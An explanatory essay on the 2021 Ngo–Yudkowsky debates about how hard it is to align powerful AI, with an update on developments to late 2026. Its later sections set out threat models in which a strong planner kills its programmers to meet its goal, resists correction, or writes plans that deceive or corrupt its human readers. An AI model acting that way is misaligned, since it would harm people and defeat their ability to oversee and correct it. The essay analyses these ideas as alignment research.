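# The 2021 Ngo–Yudkowsky conversations on the difficulty of AI alignment

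## The conversations, and the dispute over how dangerous AI could be stopped

In September 2021, the researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating how hard it would be to make very powerful artificial intelligence safe. They wrote to each other on a Discord server that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit, had opened for the purpose. MIRI later put the logs online with few changes. The discussion is long, digressive and in places bad-tempered.

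Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI and had argued for most of two decades that an AI far more capable than people would, by default, kill them. Ngo had worked on safety at DeepMind and by 2021 was working on AI governance at OpenAI. He took the danger seriously, but called himself "fairly uncertain over a broad range of possibilities" about how hard the problem would be, and thought the last decade's evidence suggested it would be easier.

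Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. He kept time, called breaks, proposed cruxes (points that would change one side's mind if settled differently) and paraphrased when Ngo and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other. He broadly shared Yudkowsky's view and said so. Others, including the researchers Carl Shulman and Beth Barnes and the investor Jaan Tallinn, added comments.

The first two sessions took place on 5 and 8 September and appeared in mid-November as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. The third, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, took place on 14 September, according to MIRI's index. On 25 September, Ngo set out his case in a shared document, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, and others argued with it in the margins. Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 4 October, and MIRI published that session on 21 February 2022 as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific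 reasoning and pivotal acts*. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the whole series, the *2021 MIRI Conversations*, which also includes debates with other people.

Before the first log was published, Yudkowsky added a warning that he looked evasive because he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo might be stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. He also asked readers not to report any point as his "main" idea, because what he talks about depends on where the other person disagrees.

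The conversations took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI was modest by later standards. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could continue a piece of text fluently but then became incoherent. Codex, a related model trained on code, turned short descriptions into programs. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence.

In the debate, *alignment* meant making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, meant an AI able to learn and act across most domains as people can, and *superintelligence* meant one far more capable than people. Ngo called a system *agentic* if it pursues large-scale goals over long periods. Yudkowsky used *consequentialism* to mean choosing actions for their predicted outcomes, not the moral theory of that name. *Corrigibility* meant an AI's willingness to let people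 correct it or shut it down.

### The pivotal act

Ngo opened by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult. He was more hopeful because he thought people might never face the full problem, since AIs would be doing most of the work past a certain point. Yudkowsky answered with an argument about who gets AGI and when.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, AGI becomes possible, and then it becomes possible to scale it to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, with many social difficulties already solved, only a very few actors have AGI for between three months and two years, and they can agree among themselves not to "crank it up", which he later explained as running it with larger bounds on its loops, over more chips. Then the know-how spreads, and sooner or later someone scales an AGI up far enough to destroy the world. For humanity to survive, one of the early actors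 must first do something that prevents this, which Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*. If people could do this without superintelligence, they could do it now, and as far as he could tell, no act available to them now would work. The early actor therefore needs an AGI aligned well enough to perform the act without killing everyone.

The engineering question is then which sufficiently large act is least dangerous and easiest to align. He expected any working solution to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about topics the task did not require. Only a small part would involve letting the AI think about one dangerous topic and hoping it did not come up with a lethal strategy.

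Yudkowsky's standard for success was not high. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He said that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the chance that everyone dies below near-certainty.

Yudkowsky's example to Ngo was to build self-replicating nanosystems, which are molecular-scale machines, release them into the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He did not propose doing this, because nanosystems in the open world would meet endless complicated details, and getting each one right would take far more alignment work than a better-chosen act. He had another act in mind but did not name it, saying only that it too lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people can discuss.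 He used "melt all GPUs" in its place because it showed roughly how much power was needed and how politically unacceptable the act would be. It also let him tell anyone who was appalled that he had no plan to do it.

This evasion prevents readers from checking whether the unnamed act is easier to align than the nanosystems, or whether an even milder act would suffice. The argument therefore depends on the general claim that every sufficient act requires dangerous cognition, and Ngo challenged that claim.

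### Ngo's alternatives

Ngo's first candidate was "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". An AI that understood the world better than people but was much less agentic might do the research that makes its successors safe. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong order. Designing nanosystems was lethally dangerous already, but solving alignment seemed to require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology "in tremendous detail", which he considered worse. Anyone able to do that safely could do some other pivotal act first, with less alignment skill. On 8 September he added that the one gameboard-flipping thing he could imagine from a mind just barely smarter than a human was building a fully aligned AI. But an AI trusted with that task would have to be fully aligned already. (Whether research ability brings danger with it is a separate argument, which the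 two pursued at length.)

Near the end of the second session, Ngo offered two more proposals, both political. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in private. Yudkowsky replied that this was not feasible given how countries behave "in history books instead of fantasy", and that a feasible version would fail to prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He also noted that the AI did very little of the work in this plan and asked why nobody was doing it already, then immediately asked readers not to try, saying it would backfire badly.

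The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger so compelling that they would scare the key decision-makers into slowing progress. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, "just about the worst domain to try to align". That is a fair objection to an AI built to persuade presidents, but a weaker one to a demonstration, because a system that visibly deceives its operators is evidence whoever presents it. Ngo did not press the point that day but returned to it in his write-up, where he expected the case for alignment to grow much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of AI misbehaving. He thought that finding and publicising such examples would be a particularly effective form of advocacy.

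These replies reflected a dilemma that Yudkowsky put to Ngo more than once. He argued that any use of AI weak enough to be safe could not save the world, and that in any use strong enough to save it, the danger lay in the part that was hard to think of. But he said that if somebody found a pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, he would drop everything else and work on that.

Ngo objected that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". It assumes the world ends unless somebody does one drastic thing within months, so every gap in an optimist's plan counts as a catastrophe, and ordinary responses by many people over many years are never considered. Ngo expected the first such systems to create great wealth and useful science, in a world that by then took AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky was willing to argue about the framing. He said a lot of people are optimistic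 because they suppose less dangerous uses of AGI can save the world, and he considered that a crux. But it was late, and Ngo agreed to work within the framing for the time being.

The objection has force but is incomplete, because Yudkowsky had derived doom rather than assumed it. His premises were a short window and a technology whose power anyone could eventually turn up, and a critic has to say which of them fails. Ngo's doubts were mostly about the window, which depends on how long the world would have roughly human-level AI before something much stronger. He did not claim to know how long that would be, and he described his intuitions about pivotal acts as "not very specific".

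Yudkowsky objected when Ngo summarized him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". He wrote that this wording was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". His own claim was conditional on current courses of action, under which he thought humanity was well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, unless a miracle occurred.

### Why the act seemed to need so much intelligence

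On 4 October the two returned to the nanosystems, and Ngo asked what thinking the job would involve. Yudkowsky was reluctant to say much because he feared helping people build AGI. He listed some steps he hoped were useless to developers: discarding the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them. All of this would have to happen in a domain that would take too much computation to simulate a billion times, so nobody could train a system on it directly. He said AlphaFold did only a small part of that work and lacked both the concepts and the machinery to invent them. He asked why a system that had such machinery would not notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

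Ngo found this "fairly persuasive". He still expected people to find increasingly clever ways of using narrow systems, for instance by training one to supply the simulations that another lacked. Yudkowsky replied that this was circular, because if there are too few real examples to train one system, there are also too few to train another to generate more. Thinking about nanotechnology made a sudden jump at the arrival of general intelligence seem more likely to Ngo, but it also made AGI seem further off, with more time beforehand to do interesting things with narrow AI.

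Soares ended the log with what he saw as the two remaining cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept and would quickly take AI from unthreatening to threatening. The second was how easily politics, or unthreatening AI, could end the dangerous period. He suspected that progress on the second would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance strategies.

### What governments could be expected to do

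That question had already produced the sharpest exchange of the series. On 14 September Ngo asked Yudkowsky how he expected governments to respond to AI. Yudkowsky said he had no detailed forecast, but he took as an upper limit the best cooperation he could find on record, which was between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear war. They had installed a direct line between their leaders, and even when provoking each other, both sides took care to avoid steps that could lead to full-scale nuclear war. He doubted that governments could manage as much in 2021.

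Yudkowsky thought governments would more likely not react at all. He compared AGI with the mortgage crisis of 2007, for which governments had prepared very little before anybody defaulted. He put the chance that any single government, such as the American or the British, would prepare no better for AGI at over 50 per cent. If governments did act, he expected them to be incompetent in ways nobody could predict in detail. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests while the national public health agency's tests were giving wrong results.

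Ngo drew a different lesson from the same pandemic, that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous expense to avoid even a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and not sane, and Soares warned him about ad hominem. Ngo explained that he wanted to show that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretations, and was not offering the lesson as his own forecast. Yudkowsky then replied that the rule did not describe the hospital tests, because they were well established, and that it would have predicted a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, which never came. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not forecast them: "I didn't even realize that was an option!"

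The pandemic doesn't fit either man's rule very well. Governments bungled testing, but they also restricted daily life more severely than Yudkowsky had imagined possible. Choosing between those precedents requires some idea of what AI danger will look like to a frightened government. Governments might respond to slow, visible harm with something like a lockdown, but they would not respond to a sudden disaster in time.

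Ngo tried to make the disagreement measurable in his write-up of 25 September. He proposed a scale of "competent power applied", meaning how much effort a government makes and how well, with American history as its marks. From least to most it ran:

- bans on chemical and biological weapons
- the response to Covid
- nuclear non-proliferation
- the International Space Station (about $75 billion for the US)
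- climate change (over $154 billion, "not very effectively")
- Project Apollo ($156 billion in 2019 dollars, and 400,000 people at its peak)
- the First World War
- the Second World War

He then placed three measures on the scale, calling the placements "wild speculations". Stopping any third country from leading in AI would take the US and China about as much as the weapons bans did. Enforcing a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy would take them about as much as the fight against climate change. A good-faith joint AGI project between them would take as much as the Apollo program.

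Yudkowsky replied that the first placement was "wholly false" and that an effort closer to the First World War was needed. He said chemical weapons were awful, nobody was getting rich from them, and both the public and elites wanted them gone, whereas AI is profitable. Stopping third countries would mean shutting chip factories and computing clusters in places that had been American allies, and threatening force if they refused. He compared it to forbidding everyone else to use advanced metal-forging so that nobody could get ahead in aircraft. He also found it odd that Ngo ranked the joint project as the hardest of the three, since it needed only two governments to agree. He said an effort like the Second World War, at the top of the scale, would start "to buy significant amounts of time", but that the world would end before any effort reached or approached that level.

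Carl Shulman, a researcher who had followed the talks, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban. He added that the ban on biological weapons had failed completely, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme ever. But he saw a flaw in the comparison with metal-forging. Forges are cheap and exist everywhere, but if dangerous AI needs very large amounts of computing, it needs the most advanced chips, which come from a single supply chain.

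Yudkowsky wrote on 4 October that he had "updated somewhat". Because the chip supply chain runs through essentially one maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML, he thought a lock on AI chips might be possible with cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. He worried that it would not last once other countries began copying the chain. Shulman thought that if ASML vanished, the whole world would not be able to replace it in two years but would in ten. One of its most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts, and China had already spent tens of billions of dollars without catching up. Yudkowsky thought those figures reasonable. This is one of the few places in the logs where an outside fact visibly changed his view, and it matters because ten years is far longer than the window of three months to two years from which his argument began. The lock would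 hold, though, only as long as dangerous AI still needed the best chips.

In the live session the same day, Ngo offered the history of nuclear weapons as a reason for hope. He said that a 1930s Yudkowsky, told how the next eighty years would go, would have called the story "insanely optimistic". People could design controls on uranium enrichment only once they knew how it worked, and Ngo thought limits on computing might be a similar means of control, one that few people saw before modern machine learning. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. But uranium is not found everywhere, centrifuges are hard to build, and nobody gains by starting a nuclear war. Bombs also did not produce gold until they passed some unmarked setting and ignited the atmosphere. He would have been much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful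 systems brought no more wealth, if better software could not keep reducing the hardware they need, and if the button that ends the world were clearly labelled.

Shulman's lock would weaken as software improved. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that governments holding all the training chips could keep a bomb-like AGI locked up for that long. He worried about a new paradigm, after which governments would have to control individual GPUs.

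Shulman also said that failure would look like countries signing a pleasant, unenforced statement of AI safety principles and then all building AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found this outcome "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

By then Ngo had also changed his view. He thought it likely that governments and wider society would put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid, and plausible but unlikely that they would match the effort on climate change. On his own scale, that would be enough to keep third countries out of the lead, but probably not enough to ban autonomous AI, and not enough for a joint project. He concluded that the efforts required were too great to justify his initial optimism about governance, and he raised his estimate of overall AI risk.

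### The record to late 2026

Five years later there are laws, although Yudkowsky had guessed there would be no reaction. In the United States, individual states passed them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law limits how capable a system a company may build, so both fall far below the Covid level on Ngo's scale.

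Shulman's observation about chips has held up better than either man's general view of governments. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and ASML's best machines have stayed out of China too. So a few governments can restrict the supply chain. But Washington did it to stay ahead of a rival while American companies kept building, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China one of its stronger chips, the H200, in exchange for a share of the revenue. The money to be made was pushing policy in the direction Yudkowsky had feared. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was sensible but included no means of verification.

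Yudkowsky took his case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Soares, which MIRI announced for 16 September 2025 as an attempt to raise the alarm "for the widest possible audience". The book calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, with advanced chips under supervision and states prepared to enforce the ban by force. He had told Ngo that a similar measure would need as much effort as a world war and would not get it. Like his 2021 stand-in for a pivotal act, the proposal targets GPUs, but governments would carry it out and no AGI would be needed. He may have come to think better of governments, but more likely he thought people would have to stop the race themselves because nobody could align an AGI well enough to perform the pivotal act. MIRI's index records that in the autumn of 2021 he already saw almost no progress on alignment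 and had no promising research idea that might change that.

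## Whether an AI can be very good at science without being dangerous

Ngo's proposal to use AI for alignment research depended on his view that people could build an AI that understood the world much better than they do while being "significantly less agentic". Such a system would become very good at research before it became very good at seeking power, and for a while people could ask it questions fairly safely. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system could exist but doubted that anyone would build it first.

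Ngo argued from the difference between how humans evolved and how engineers train AI. Humans evolved in environments where they constantly had to keep themselves alive, and in groups where power over others was an advantage. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over the tribe. Evolution did very little to make their brains good at science. An engineer who trains a neural network on scientific problems optimizes it heavily for science and hardly at all for gaining power. So Ngo expected that an AI as good at science as Einstein would be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

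Ngo also thought humans had become good at learning because genes carry little of what parents know, so every child has to learn it again. If genes passed on more, he thought, individual people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks don't have this limit on what can be passed on. Yudkowsky agreed at once.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the published log, thought Ngo and Yudkowsky were both wrong about the genome. He wrote that most of it is junk, so lack of space cannot be what keeps knowledge out. Another commenter replied that useful genes are harder to maintain than junk, because selection has to keep repairing the damage that mutations do to them. Wentworth answered that the difficulty of maintaining each gene is fixed and does not increase as more genes carry knowledge. Ngo conceded that space was probably not the main reason, and put more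 weight on the difficulty of getting knowledge out of parents' brains into genes, and out of genes into children's brains. His argument holds in that form, since children still have to learn almost everything.

On 5 September Ngo described a system that people train on experiments lasting a few hours or days, and that becomes very good at finding patterns in the data. If they left it running for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text, because long-term memory is a separate skill that nobody had trained. Yudkowsky said that limiting an AI's attention span was among his own tactics for reducing danger, though he did not think all those tactics together made the problem safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000.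 Another tenfold increase would not have surprised him, and would have surprised Ngo only a little, since Ngo assumed it would happen eventually.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Developers can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to lack the skill just because it was trained only on red ones. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network through many small corrections, will find patterns for driving that work on cars of any colour.

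Yudkowsky's claim was about what training finds first. When Ngo summarised him as saying that a capable AI "will need to be able to" search in a very general way, Yudkowsky objected that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space". He said an AI that can drive only red cars is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. But he thought the first red-car driver that gradient descent finds is liable to drive blue cars too, and he expected people to have very little time to find one that drives only red cars.

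Yudkowsky argued that hard problems contain many smaller ones. Training could find a separate method for each, but a few overlapping, general patterns will often solve them all, and many kinds of search will find those patterns first. He took it as a hint from human history that the brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars. People can build nuclear power stations even though their ancestors were never selected for that, only for skills such as chipping flint axes and outwitting rivals.

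The analogy with red and blue cars illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. Everyone knows that red and blue cars drive alike, but Ngo was asking whether doing science and seizing power are alike. Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining what they have in common. He argued that Ngo could still correct for not knowing this, because people who don't know what two skills have in common will think them more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance also leads people to treat different abilities as one. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any thinking being to both see and hear. If ignorance can lead to either mistake, it gives Ngo no reason to move towards Yudkowsky's view in particular.

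GPT-3 was the closest thing they had to a test case. Ngo noted that it could do some reasoning while being barely agentic. Yudkowsky replied that it had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, which made it very unlike humans, who have a few deep patterns that solve many kinds of problem. One could check for shallowness by seeing whether a system failed on an example slightly outside its training data. He wanted to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a 27-by-18 rectangle, but he admitted that Codex had already shown the two skills to be close.

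Ngo thought that memorising patterns and understanding lay on a continuous spectrum. To memorise more patterns, a system has to find abstractions and use one part of a pattern to infer another, and so it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky accepted the reasoning, but replied that it did not show that GPT-like systems could keep improving until they understood as deeply as humans, since earlier designs had run into limits.

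### From theorems to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought some kinds of intellectual work were less dangerous than others, and he was least worried about proofs that a computer can check. He imagined aliens promising an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In that case, he would try to build a shallow mind that learned patterns of proof by setting itself problems, and that used memory and search to make up for its limited understanding. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. The machine would need an outer procedure to direct its search, but it might never need to reflect on itself.

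Ngo guessed that science was harder to make safe than mathematics because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said this was one factor, and that another was that science involves forming hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model it. Many kinds of science also require experiments, and designing one is already a form of planning, because the AI has to search for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. Yudkowsky thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run might be less dangerous than one doing active science, though more dangerous than one doing mathematics.

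Ngo saw these as differences of degree. Some physics is barely separable from mathematics, he said, and a scientist needs far less influence over the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence mattered less than the abilities needed to have any. In the sixteenth century, he said, a single mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard to supply as a million.

Nanotechnology was more dangerous still. Yudkowsky thought an AI could perhaps, but "not by default", design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities and never learning generally enough to understand people. If the work were no different in kind from protein folding, people could perhaps do it with an AlphaFold 3 that was as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not believe the two were that similar, but he counted a shallow nanoengineer among the more plausible miracles that could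 be named in advance.

This ranking led Ngo to predict, in his write-up of 25 September, that AIs would surpass people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while remaining far from general intelligence. He assumed Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky wrote in the margin that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He was not so fine with AI designing nanomachines, because that, unlike proving the Riemann hypothesis, could lead to a pivotal act.

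### Chimpanzees, people and GPT-3

Ngo and Yudkowsky both looked to human evolution for evidence about how general ability arises. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees, although the two species diverged recently in evolutionary terms. If a change in how the brain works explains this difference in ability, an AI might undergo a similar change and quickly become able to do almost anything.

Ngo thought such a change unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and evolution had so little time. He attributed the gap to three other differences. Human brains are three or four times as large, people have small adaptations for learning from each other, such as infants' attention to speech, and children grow up in a rich culture. On this account, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but nothing directs it towards technology. They evolved without accumulated culture, so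 there was little selection for using intelligence in that way. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so later ones cannot get the same sudden gain from it.

He drew two odd predictions from this. A species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to their surroundings, would be better at science than people. An AI trained only to answer questions would struggle with other real-world tasks, more like a chimpanzee learning science than an adult learning a new subject. Barnes objected to the second prediction because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than living among chimpanzees and doing science. This is a good objection, because an AI that can answer questions about the world already has much of the knowledge it would need to act in it.

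Yudkowsky had given a different account of how human intelligence became general on 8 September. Early humans may have become somewhat cleverer through something like sexual selection for making neatly chipped axes. Outwitting other people then became an advantage. This required modelling them, and a mind that can model others can also model itself. Human intelligence became general even though people were still living on the same savannah.

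Yudkowsky did not answer Ngo's three differences one by one. He wrote that he had a more detailed picture but would not publish it because he feared it would help people build AGI. On 4 October he added that learning any specifics about intelligence should move a person towards his view. Ngo replied that learning more about chimpanzees had moved him away from it. Because Yudkowsky kept his model private, readers cannot evaluate it, and Ngo's explanation went largely unanswered.

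That evening Ngo argued that someone of low intelligence has nearly the same brain as Einstein, and also has whatever general ability chimpanzees lack. He expected AI to become better at research than such a person before it became general. He thought it would then be strange if narrow AI stopped improving in the small gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limits of narrow AI lay below both of them. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and they took someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence as the example.

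Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on a test for comparing GPT-3 with people. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to it when a government prints money. Yudkowsky said this did not match the human's training to GPT-3's, and that a fair test would have people read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and practise writing more of them. He thought GPT-3 had breadth without depth, and that being better than people at rearranging sentences meant no more than a calculator being better at arithmetic. Ngo asked about a later model that could hold its own against a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether it would make points that no professor had ever made. Ngo thought that was a very high standard, and was not sure most professors had met it.

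### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has since cleared that bar in mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem several decades old, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 20 November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote in a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's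 most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Alpöge still did part of the work, guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Even so, Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 no longer fits its successors, because nobody can produce a new proof of this kind by rearranging old sentences. These models are far better at mathematical research than a person at the 10th percentile. His guess about the limits of narrow AI can be right only if such models already count as generally intelligent.

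The proof does not refute his view of theorem-proving, since he had said he could accept this result. It also doesn't show how deep the thinking was. On 4 October 2021 Ngo predicted that mathematics was like Go, so a machine could do it shallowly, and Yudkowsky had a similar sense that it was shallower than science. He was more doubtful that shallow systems would produce correct science papers within five years. He thought a system that could write them had probably learned shallow pieces that added up to something deep. If Claude is deep in that sense, depth has not so far been enough to make an AI try to take over. Yudkowsky could reply that Claude is not yet deep enough, and the logs contain no measure of depth that would show who was right.

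Claude is also very different from the AI mathematician the two men imagined, which knew little except mathematics. It is a general-purpose model that can write software and work as an agent. Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result, then volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. This was harmless, but showed more initiative than a theorem-prover would need.

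The results also fit Yudkowsky's ranking in that work a computer can check has advanced faster than work that people have to follow and judge, which was the first difference between mathematics and science that he and Ngo had discussed. Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). In August he had announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described the paper in Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written".

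Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which he called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that may be able to enrich it further. The post is much more alarmed than his 2021 note in the margin of Ngo's write-up, but the two are compatible, because the note considered what anyone could do with a proof and the post considered what else the same methods could produce. He had also said in 2021 that theorem-provers would probably be slower than other systems to generalise to taking over the world, not that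 they never would.

It is uncertain whether the methods carry over. Williams suggested that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argued that superhuman research had arrived before broad real-world autonomy, even though companies were training their models for both. He thought this order was lucky. Ngo had predicted roughly the same order, which suggests that the two abilities are less closely linked than driving red cars and driving blue cars.

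The gap may not last, because models are getting better at long tasks, which is where Ngo expected his imagined agent to fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model succeeds at half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported a length of about an hour for the best model, on mostly software tasks, and found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Models have since gone well beyond an hour.

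Ngo's agent stayed forgetful because its training did not reward remembering. Companies have a strong incentive to train models that remember, because a model that can finish long jobs is worth more. Yudkowsky had warned in 2021 that profitable tasks seemed much more problematic than proving theorems. But the METR figures, like the proofs, come mostly from work that a computer can score, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could plan laboratory experiments or design nanosystems without also learning to understand and manipulate the people around it.

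## Yudkowsky's argument about planning, and why he expected AI to resist correction

Ngo accepted that a strong enough planner would be dangerous, but he doubted that the useful part of planning had to come with the danger. On 8 September he asked Yudkowsky to explain consequentialism, Yudkowsky's term for the idea that seemed to link the two. Yudkowsky warned that he had never found a good way to teach it. He compared the people he argued with to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated machine.

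### The cat and the time machine

Ngo gave the example of a cat's visual cortex recognising a mouse, which he would describe as pattern recognition rather than a search for results that score well. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the rest of the cat has to find movements that end with a caught mouse, and that it manages this from many starting positions. He took this as evidence of a search, because if the outcome stays the same when circumstances vary, something in the system is picking actions that lead to it.

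Ngo suggested that the search must happen somewhere between seeing and moving. Yudkowsky thought a person could look there and find no search. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments may happen all over its brain, and next time the cat just looks up the adjusted patterns. These patterns all point towards catching mice because past failures tuned them that way. People do this too, but they also picture plans and choose among them, which he gave as part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats do not.

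Yudkowsky had reached the general idea through a story he once wrote about time travel, and he gave Ngo a version of it in which a faulty time machine emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but if the outputs that lead to the most paperclips also kill the people standing next to it, it emits those. For Yudkowsky, the danger lay in a fact about the world, that killing the programmers would result in more paperclips, and any sufficiently strong search for ways to get more paperclips would find it. A superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine, since it could not control the result of a fair lottery, but he did not expect it to miss a strategy that people can see.

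The time machine example shows that a system can be dangerous without being malicious. It is less helpful for understanding the systems that people train, because the time machine ranks every possible output by a single criterion, and Ngo wanted to know whether training produces systems that do this.

### A planner that only writes plans

Ngo asked whether a planning system could write plans without pursuing them, the way a visual cortex can recognise objects without pursuing outcomes. People would read the plans and decide what to do. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path to an outcome no matter what kind of system finds it. If a superintelligence designed a nanomachine, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype the DNA sequence into an email instead of letting the superintelligence send it to the laboratory.

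Ngo then narrowed the proposal to a planner that people give a goal and a hypothetical situation, and that returns a plan that would work in that situation. This planner reasons about consequences, but it differs from an agent that chooses its words to get something for itself. In the notes he wrote after his second session with Yudkowsky, Ngo defined a consequentialist as something that both has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals.

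Yudkowsky conceded that such a system was possible in principle and might be noticeably less dangerous, since it would not be optimising the real world. But he doubted that training would produce it. A network rewarded for good plans in imaginary situations need not end up caring only about imaginary situations. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary case might also do so in reality. He also called the planner "only one line of outer shell command away" from the thing everyone feared, because somebody could describe the real world to it as if it were another hypothetical. It would then be planning for the real world without any change to its internal workings.

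The last of these replies shows only that a safe planner would be easy to misuse, whereas Ngo was asking what the planner would do if used carefully. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, identified the missing premise in November, during his own debate with Yudkowsky in the same series. Shah asked whether a cleverer Yudkowsky would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. Soares answered that Yudkowsky could write one but would not want to, and Yudkowsky later said much the same. So the argument for danger also assumes that the planner has the wrong aims. Soares agreed that a powerful system that only produced correctable plans for a given goal would mostly solve the problem, but said that aiming such a system was the hard part.

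Shah had taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan for building nanosystems was dangerous, whoever wrote it. He now understood Yudkowsky to be making a narrower claim, which is much easier to defend: reading a plan adds little safety, because a superintelligence with bad aims would choose a plan that its readers found convincing.

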